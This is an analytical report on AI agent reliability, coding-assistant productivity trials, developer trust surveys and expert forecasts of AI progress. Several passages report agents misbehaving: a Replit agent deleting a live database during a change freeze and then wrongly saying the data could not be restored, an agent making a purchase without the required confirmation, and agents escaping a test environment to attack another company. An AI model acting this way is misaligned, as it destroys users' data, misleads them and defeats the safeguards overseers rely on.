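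Their answer is right about agents that succeed 60% or 80% of the time, but consistency has to rise with accuracy well before accuracy reaches 100%. If a is the average success rate, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The argument about harder benchmarks is also weaker than it looks, because a new benchmark doesn't make an existing job, such as handling an airline's refunds, any harder. An agent could come close to 100% accuracy on a fixed job like that.

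How accurate an agent must be depends on the job. In *New Paper*, a post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes work need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before the pattern of their failures stops mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach that level.

The post acknowledges that this view could be wrong. If the trend in the draft continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. Rabanser and colleagues reject that projection because they expect something like Karpathy's march of nines. Their data can't show which is right, because the models they tested are still too far from the last few nines.

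### Agents in paid work

Questions in benchmarks such as GAIA have short, definite answers, unlike most paid work. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

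That score dates from October 2025, before the release of seven of the 15 models in the Princeton study, so it is a poor guide to what the best agents can do now. A score from a single attempt also doesn't show whether an agent that fails a task lacks the capability or has it but is unreliable.

Companies that use agents tend to limit how much they do without human involvement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 cases in depth for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). In 68% of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Most teams used a ready-made model and controlled it with written instructions, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate its work. Practitioners found reliability the most difficult part of development.

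Ten steps is a sensible limit if mistakes compound. An agent with a 1% chance of making an uncorrected error at each step gets through ten steps without one 90% of the time, but through 100 steps only 37% of the time. The survey covers agents built on models from 2025 or earlier, and companies may since have raised the limit. It also shows that an unreliable agent can be worth having. A person who reviews each result can throw out the bad ones, and Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults.

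Without that review, customers find the mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline refused the refund and argued to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages. In 2025 OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought something without getting the required confirmation.

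The best-known case of this kind happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the application's live database. Its messages then stated that he could not restore the data, but he did.

Incidents like these prove that an agent can fail badly, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often it does, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have caught the weakness in advance, for example by checking whether the agent still obeyed a ban on deleting the database after the ban was reworded. Their claim is plausible but made in hindsight, since they did not run those tests on Replit's agent.

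After the incident, Replit began separating the database an agent works on during development from the one that customers use. The same mistake would then destroy only test data, even if the model were just as likely to make it.

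## Programmers and coding assistants

Programmers were among the first to work with language models all day. A coding assistant can suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, answer questions about a project, or work as an agent that edits files and runs tests. Programmers often see these assistants fail, and they know enough to recognise many of the failures. If daily use makes people good judges of a tool, programmers should be good judges of coding assistants. In this section, "practitioners" means professional programmers and other technical workers who use these assistants.

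### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, which measures agents' time horizons, ran a randomised trial of coding assistants between February and June 2025. Sixteen programmers did 246 ordinary tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

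Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Simulated coin flips then assigned 136 tasks to be done with AI allowed and 110 without it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or the number of changes that programmers submitted. AI can raise both counts without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code. METR's developers fixed their list of tasks before the coin flip, so the researchers could compare the time that similar tasks took:

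S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The researchers also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists to predict the result.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
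| Measured result | +19% |

Developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but still believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The average completion times differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Correcting for this reduces the slowdown to 19%.

The trial had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the true effect could be very small. But a 20% saving is far outside that interval. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the developers misjudged the assistant than that the assistant slowed them down much.

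### Why the developers did not notice

By the trial's figures, a task that takes 60 minutes without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% will conclude that the task would have taken about 89 minutes by hand (71 / 0.8). She can't check this, because she does the task only once.

The developers were much better at judging things they could observe. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Programmers learn how long each finished task took, but never how long it would have taken if they had made the opposite choice about using AI.

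The programmers also knew that the assistant was unreliable. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They could have had a low opinion of its current reliability and still overestimated how much it helped. After taking part in the study, they lowered their estimate of the time saved from 24% to 20%, which closed only about a tenth of the gap between their forecast and the measured result.

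Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. Its output was unreliable, the projects were large and complicated, and the developers already knew them very well. The assistant also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they had too little data to test so many explanations separately.

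Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which can easily be mistaken for taking less time. The evidence is unclear on whether they knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier. They did not clearly get faster with practice over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

An assistant may help more on a small new project, or with code that the programmer doesn't know. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) describes a paper that combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those who used GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, completed about 26% more tasks a week. The combined sample is much larger than METR's, but a programmer can raise the task count by splitting one task into two, a weakness that METR wanted to avoid.

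The trial is evidence that using a fallible tool is not enough to make people humble about it. The developers were overconfident in the assistant even after rejecting more of its suggestions than they accepted.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers from the first trial returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they did more than 800 tasks. METR published these results in February 2026:

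| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimate for the returning developers moved 37 percentage points toward a saving, and their new interval barely overlaps the old one. Both new intervals are still consistent with no effect.

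METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

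An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take an hour by hand and 54 minutes with AI, and two that each take five hours by hand and one hour with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 18 hours to 9.2, a saving of 49%. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. This is likely, but it assumes that the tasks developers held back are roughly the ones where AI really helps most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its developers expected to save time and did not. Still, a person is less likely to misjudge the difference between 20 hours and two hours than the difference between 60 minutes and 71.

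The experiment had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged people from working without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

### How much faster workers say they are

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how the question was worded.

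Speed and value differ because people take on new tasks when those tasks become cheap. METR gives the example of somebody who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks

The person can truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9 times, although the website may be worth little and nobody would have built it by hand.

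The reported speed-up is also far above anything in METR's experiments. A saving of 18% means working about 1.2 times as fast (1 / 0.82), and even 38%, the most favourable end of that interval, means only 1.6 times. The true figure could be higher than 1.6, because the survey covers different people and somewhat later tools, and the experiment probably missed some of the biggest savings. But the respondents also said, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At about the same time, the developers in the first trial believed that AI was saving them 20% of their time, which would have made them a similar 1.25 times as fast, but the measurements showed that they were slower.

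METR has doubts about the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. Seven respondents claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or made them too low. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If so, knowing about one trial did more to correct people's estimates than months of using the tools.

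### What can be concluded about late 2026

The 19% slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and experts working on code they knew well, so it would be a mistake to apply it to today's agents. METR thinks it likely that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, and its second experiment, though flawed, also suggests this. Agents have improved further since then, so most programmers in late 2026 probably save time on many tasks, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

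Companies' own figures don't establish how much time agents save either. According to Libnanews, Uber attributed more than 70% of its proposed code changes to agents in August 2026. This shows that a large company relies on agents for a lot of routine work, but a proposed change can be one line or a thousand, so the percentage can't be converted into hours saved.

### Distrust and daily use

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known survey of their opinions. In the 2025 edition, 84% of respondents used AI tools in their development work or planned to, and 47% used them every day (Stack Overflow, 2025). Yet 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and only 33% trusted it. The most common complaint, from 66%, was about answers that are almost right, which in code are often silent failures.

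More experienced developers were more wary:

| Work experience | Trust the output | Distrust it | Highly distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 years | 34.1% | 43.2% | 17.5% |
| 5–10 years | 33.1% | 45.8% | 19.7% |
| More than 10 years | 31.1% | 47.4% | 20.7% |

The differences are small, though too large to be chance in a survey of this size. Senior programmers may also work on older and larger projects, where METR's developers said AI did worse. They could then be correctly judging the tool to be less useful for their work, without being more cautious by temperament.

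Programmers can distrust an assistant and still use it heavily, because they can check each suggestion and reject the bad ones. In the same survey, 52% said AI had improved their productivity. The METR trial gives a reason to trust their reports of errors, which they see directly, more than their estimates of time saved.

Heavier use does not seem to increase distrust either. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports a smaller survey from early 2026 in which 47% of people who used AI weekly named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with it, compared with 38% of daily users. Use may build trust, or people who distrust the tools may use them less.

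The commentary in the 2025 survey results wrongly reports that the share of professional developers who think AI tools struggle with complex tasks had fallen to 29%. In the survey's own figures, 29% thought the tools handled such tasks well, while 41% rated them bad or very poor.

### The 2026 survey

Stack Overflow (2026) published the next edition of its survey on 6 October 2026, with 30,903 responses from volunteers in 169 countries, collected between 23 June and 5 August. Libnanews reports that almost half of those who answered said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions.

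Wide use and limited trust therefore persisted. It is harder to tell whether distrust rose or fell, because the 2026 survey added conditions to the answer options. Someone who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose "when I can verify it" in 2026 without having changed her mind. The new wording is more informative about autonomy because it separates people who would use an answer after checking it from the few who would rely on it for something important.

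The closest recent figures on experience come from a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, described in IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). JetBrains asked developers how AI's solutions compared with their own. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% rated AI's solutions as better, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. This is consistent with the 2025 pattern, though the gap may exist because more experienced developers write better code.

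Beginners may also find it harder to judge an assistant's answers. Libnanews describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 52 engineers, most of them junior, wrote two features with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an assistant averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. The quiz did not measure lasting skill, but someone who understands the code less well is less likely to notice a small error in an answer.

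All the Stack Overflow figures come from people who chose to answer. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that the company recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part. Programmers who now put all their questions to an AI have less reason to visit, which could make the sample too sceptical of AI. Having over 30,000 responses does not correct this bias. Stack Overflow also sells companies access to knowledge that people have checked, so it benefits if those companies believe that AI needs such knowledge.

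### Karpathy changes his mind

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, whose work on self-driving cars had left him wary of demonstrations, told Dwarkesh Patel that coding agents had been of little use for his latest project, nanochat. Nanochat is a small but complete program for building a chatbot like ChatGPT. The agents kept misreading his code because it was unconventional, and they tried to add standard parts that he had deliberately left out. He wrote most of it himself and let a model complete lines as he typed. But he found agents useful for routine code that is common on the web.

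In February 2026 he wrote on X that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He credited newer models, which he said produced better code and kept going through long tasks. As an example, he described asking an agent to set up a system for analysing video from his home cameras. The agent finished in about half an hour, solving several problems along the way, and gave him a report. He thought the job could have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

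He no longer claimed that agents were useful only for routine code and the occasional simple job. He still said they need a person to direct and check them, and he said they did best on well-specified tasks with testable results. The post was about programming, and in it he did not withdraw his estimate that agents would need about a decade to do an employee's work.

In March he reported that an agent had spent about two days running experiments on nanochat, the project where agents had been so little help five months before. The changes it found cut the training time for one version of the model by about 11%. The task suited an agent because every experiment ended in a score that showed whether the change had worked.

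Karpathy's October assessment was an expert's first-hand report, and it was out of date within about two months. His new opinion is also based on his own use, the kind of evidence that misled METR's developers. But he could see whether the agent had finished the job, while they had to imagine how long a task would have taken without AI. His reversal is therefore good evidence that agents could by then complete such tasks, but weaker evidence of how much time they save.

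Many other programmers changed their minds over the same period. JetBrains asked developers which tasks they would be willing to leave to AI, and @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) gives the answers:

| | April–June 2025 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would let AI write the main application code | 18% | 50% |
| Would let AI write tests | 55% | 75% |
| Would leave code review entirely to AI | 33% | 43% |
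| Would not yet leave debugging to AI | 76% | 54% |

Use of agents rose too. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April 2026 survey used agents at work every day, up from 14% in the 2025 survey, although the two samples may differ. In 2025, 38% said they had no plans to use agents.

Programmers rely on AI less for reviewing code than for writing it, which is consistent with the small share who trust it with important decisions. When an agent writes code, a person usually still reads it before release. Letting AI do the review as well removes that check, and in mid-2026 only a minority of the developers JetBrains surveyed were ready to do that.

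## What practitioners say about capability and autonomy

The programmers in these surveys were judging tools they already use. People who call practitioners humble about AI are usually also referring to their views of its future. Surveys about the future mostly reach researchers. In this section, "practitioners" means academic researchers, engineers who build or maintain models in companies, and staff at the leading AI laboratories. No survey seems to have asked all three groups the same questions.

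### Whether scaling will be enough

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cites a much-quoted survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional association of researchers. In the survey, 76% of 475 researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scaling means using more data, bigger models and more computing power, and Brookings defines AGI as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence.

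The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, but they chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions on. In the chapters that give a response rate, it ranges from 31% to 55%. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and those with strong views on AGI were presumably more likely to answer.

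The question also doesn't specify a date. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail may expect a better method next year, or not in her lifetime. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the online publication Cybernews of 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Of these, 54 said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Those figures add up to 122, so if all 103 people answered both questions, at least 19 must have said both. The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe, but it shows that someone can doubt current methods and still expect AGI soon.

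Among AAAI's respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, a rival, older approach that uses explicit rules and logic. Researchers who work on symbolic AI have something to gain if scaling fails, though they may also know better than most what scaled models lack. Brookings lists the limitations that AAAI's report identified, including weaknesses in long-term planning, memory and generalising beyond the training data. The X-ray models had the last of these weaknesses.

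AAAI's survey covered reliability more directly, and around 60% of those who answered disagreed that factuality (avoiding false statements) or trustworthiness would soon be solved. Systems could improve a great deal without fully solving either problem. Most respondents (59%) also thought trustworthiness was ill-defined.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who chaired the chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, reports that 79% of about 170 respondents disagreed with the statement that the "current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality" of research and development. The statement does not specify whose perception, or whether it is too high or too low. Brooks takes the answers as a complaint about hype, and he is probably right, because 74% also agreed that hype was driving the direction of research.

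### When machines could do every task

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has invited people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals to forecast AI progress. The main question is when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption and consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it.

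AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates:

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

From 2016 to 2022 the predicted date hardly moved, so the wait shortened mostly because six years had passed. The big change came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, before respondents could have seen the agents of 2025 and 2026.

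These dates do not describe a typical researcher. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, which gives that person's probability Fᵢ(t) that such machines will be possible by year t. It then averages the curves of all n people:

F(t) = (1/n) · Σ Fᵢ(t)

The published date is the year when F(t), the average probability, reaches 50%. Suppose half the researchers were certain of 2030 and the other half were certain of 2090. The average would stay at 50% for 60 years, and one more respondent could move the published date from 2030 to 2090. Real answers are less extreme, but researchers still disagree a lot, which a single date doesn't show. The 2023 respondents collectively gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

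"Every task" is also an extreme standard, since it includes plumbing and surgery. A researcher could answer 2042 and still expect AI to do most office work by 2030, so the date is a poor measure of what she expects of AI in the near term. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about particular tasks, and the forecasts were fairly bold for the time. Respondents collectively gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could build a website that processes payments, or fine-tune a language model.

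Forecasts for the near term and for human-level AI can move in opposite directions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late-2019 survey that included some people who had also answered a survey in 2016. This group's forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change may have been due to chance. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected several near-term milestones sooner than researchers in the earlier survey had.

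### Tasks, occupations and who replies

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation could be fully automated. The 2024 survey's forecast was a 50% chance by 2098, compared with 2042 for every task. The gap was similar in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks.

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so a consistent forecaster would not give a later date for occupations. Yet the survey's forecast was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. That 56-year gap is nearly three times as large as the change in the forecast after eight years of progress in AI. Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey does not know why the gap is so large. One guess is that people asked about occupations think of a particular job, such as nurse or judge, and consider whether anybody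 would want a machine in it, although the question is about feasibility. A writer can make the surveyed researchers look humble or bold by choosing which date to quote.

The dates also depend on who replies. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. In 2023, AI Impacts found that most groups had replied at similar rates, which is reassuring, though those who replied could still differ from those who didn't in ways it hadn't checked. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom had a more obvious problem. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of its 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI.

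*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts' latest survey may also have the opposite problem. Its researchers think it under-represents the leading laboratories, whose staff now publish less at the conferences used to choose whom to invite.

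### The forecasting panel of 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's expert panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, so not all of its "experts" are practitioners. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

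The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050.

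People often quote 2050 without the condition. If there is only an 80% chance that it happens at all, the chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The median expert put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% around 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people.

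So the institute's respondents expect AGI roughly 15 years later than AI Impacts' respondents expect machines that can do every task. Most of the differences in definition should have made the institute's date earlier, since its definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. Its respondents had also seen better models. The later date must come from the mix of people, from having to predict when a panel would agree, or from some other effect of the wording. The gap therefore does not show that one group is humbler than the other.

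The institute also asked about METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks. This question measures near-term views better, and it partly covers reliability because the metric requires 80% success.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 (median) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
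| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching 8 hours would take about 2.4 doublings. If it doubled every four months, roughly the recent pace, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there in autumn 2027. For it to take until the start of 2030, the doubling time would have to be about 18 months. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 implies a doubling time of about seven months, so they apparently expected a sharp slowdown after that.

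This is the clearest evidence in any of these surveys of a modest view of near-term capability. But there was reason to doubt that view even before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, close to what the experts had forecast for December.

The panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact when asked in 2026 than they had in 2025. Both times, members estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

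### Little evidence on autonomy

None of these questions directly measures whether people expect AI to work without a person checking it in the next few years. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore adoption. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI while a person still approved everything it did.

The closest evidence is about what people allow AI to do now. Few developers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey trusted AI with important decisions, and most agents in Pan and colleagues' survey took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. These people may be cautious only about today's systems and plan to loosen the limits as those systems improve.

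One forecast comes closer to addressing autonomy. Portfolio reports that experts on the institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. But an employee who checks every line of an AI's draft is also getting assistance, so the figure could be high even if AI systems had very little autonomy. Practitioners may often have modest expectations for near-term autonomy, but these surveys do not establish that.

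### Experts compared with the public

Experts generally expect more of AI than the public does, whereas they should expect less if working with AI made people think less of it. In the panel's results above, the public gave the lowest forecast on every measure. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. It also reports a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

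Pew's and the panel's results are close for experts (56% and 57.5%) but not for the public (17% and 42%). Differences in wording, timing or how each organisation finds members of the public could explain this. The figure is higher for experts than for the public in both surveys, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Whether people expect AI to do good is also separate from how capable they expect it to be. Someone can think that AI will be limited but useful, or extremely powerful and disastrous.

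Most of the researchers in these surveys are therefore humble compared with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but not compared with the public. In September 2026, Brockman suggested that OpenAI's new model Astra might mark the beginning of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*. The panel's median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do, according to Portfolio.

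### Laboratory staff who want to slow down

Some of the strongest recent statements from inside the laboratories are warnings that AI is progressing too fast. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, claimed that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

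On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little, because a company could stop on its own without waiting for the others.

People who ask for a slowdown accept only part of the humble view. They doubt that anyone can make AI systems behave reliably, but they are very confident that the systems will soon be much more capable. If they expected progress to stall, they would have much less reason to ask for a slowdown.

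The number of their colleagues who agree is unknown. Coxon said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he also said that many at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Irving, interviewed for a series by Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, put the chance of human extinction at about one in two. Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews and acknowledged that the sample was not representative, because it had found people through its own contacts and too many of them worked on safety.

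Researchers outside the laboratories are divided on the pace of AI development. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% said faster development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose a slower one.

### What each group sees and stands to gain

Academics see published papers and released models, but usually not the models that a laboratory is still testing. According to AAAI's report, researchers increasingly work for companies because the necessary hardware is easier to get there. Academics also compete for research money, and other ideas would get less of it if everyone believed that scaling was enough. In AAAI's survey, 73% of those who answered the questions on factuality called research on new kinds of neural network important or very important. They may be right, but they were also endorsing work that many researchers would like to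 do.

Engineers in ordinary companies see what happens when a customer's data are missing or a supplier changes a model. Many of them know specialised or older models best, and those may be a poor guide to the newest ones. Engineers who promise too much are held responsible when the model breaks, but few people will blame them for being too careful. There seems to be no good survey of what such engineers expect in the next few years. The interviews and focus groups described earlier covered the systems participants were running, and the surveys of programmers mainly covered coding tools.

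Laboratory staff often see new models first, so they may notice a jump in capability before outsiders do. But they see less of the places where people use the models, such as a clinic with a slow internet connection. Their employers also benefit from bold forecasts. Fortune (2025) points out that predictions of early AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars companies spend on computing.

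A call to slow down is to some extent testimony against the speaker's financial interest, but a warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and his resignation makes his denial easier to believe. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

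The available data do not allow a clean comparison of these groups. AAAI asked a mostly academic group about scaling, Stack Overflow asked programmers about trust, and Palisade interviewed laboratory staff about extinction. The apparent differences between their answers are partly due to the different questions they were asked.

### How experience might shape belief

Some practitioners say that experience made them cautious. The most direct example is Andrej Karpathy, who has described how self-driving cars made him wary of demonstrations. In a 2024 remark quoted by Brookings, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the history of the whole field as people "being overly optimistic" and then discovering that the problem was harder than they had thought. Brooks writes that many people who have worked in AI for decades struggle to remain honest brokers when newcomers make unrealistic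 claims. He cites social scientists who studied how to help truck drivers who would be displaced by self-driving trucks, which then did not arrive when expected.

LeCun and Brooks draw on other people's failed predictions, which is a different experience from being on call when a model breaks. Seeing predictions fail could make someone sceptical of forecasts without changing her opinion of any particular system.

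Other people with long experience have come to the opposite view. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, says researchers used to think that AI was decades or centuries away but that "it might be just in a few years". IBTimes Australia also reports that Hinton considers a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable. All three watched the technology develop over roughly the same decades, but LeCun seems to have been impressed by how often optimists were wrong, and Bengio by how fast the recent systems arrived.

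Even a failure can raise someone's opinion of what AI can do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test worked and get around it. This was a serious failure of reliability, since nobody wanted the agents to do it, but it also showed that they could coordinate and break into a company's systems. An engineer whose model misses half its inputs for a month sees no such evidence of capability.

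Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that consumers who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. The study is sometimes taken as evidence that knowledge makes people humble, but the difference did not come from a belief among less knowledgeable consumers that AI was more capable. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe at what it did.

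The study is therefore compatible with the surveys in which experts expect more from AI than the public does. Someone who knows how a language model works may find it less wonderful and still expect it to transform her industry. The study offers only indirect evidence about engineers, because it compared consumers by their knowledge of AI, not by how many failures they had dealt with.

Neither testimony nor correlation can prove that failures cause the caution. People do not always know why they believe something, and they may cite a memorable failure to explain an opinion they would have held anyway. Cautious people may also choose jobs in testing and maintenance, and people who expect rapid progress may apply to the laboratories, in which case their beliefs would come before their experience.

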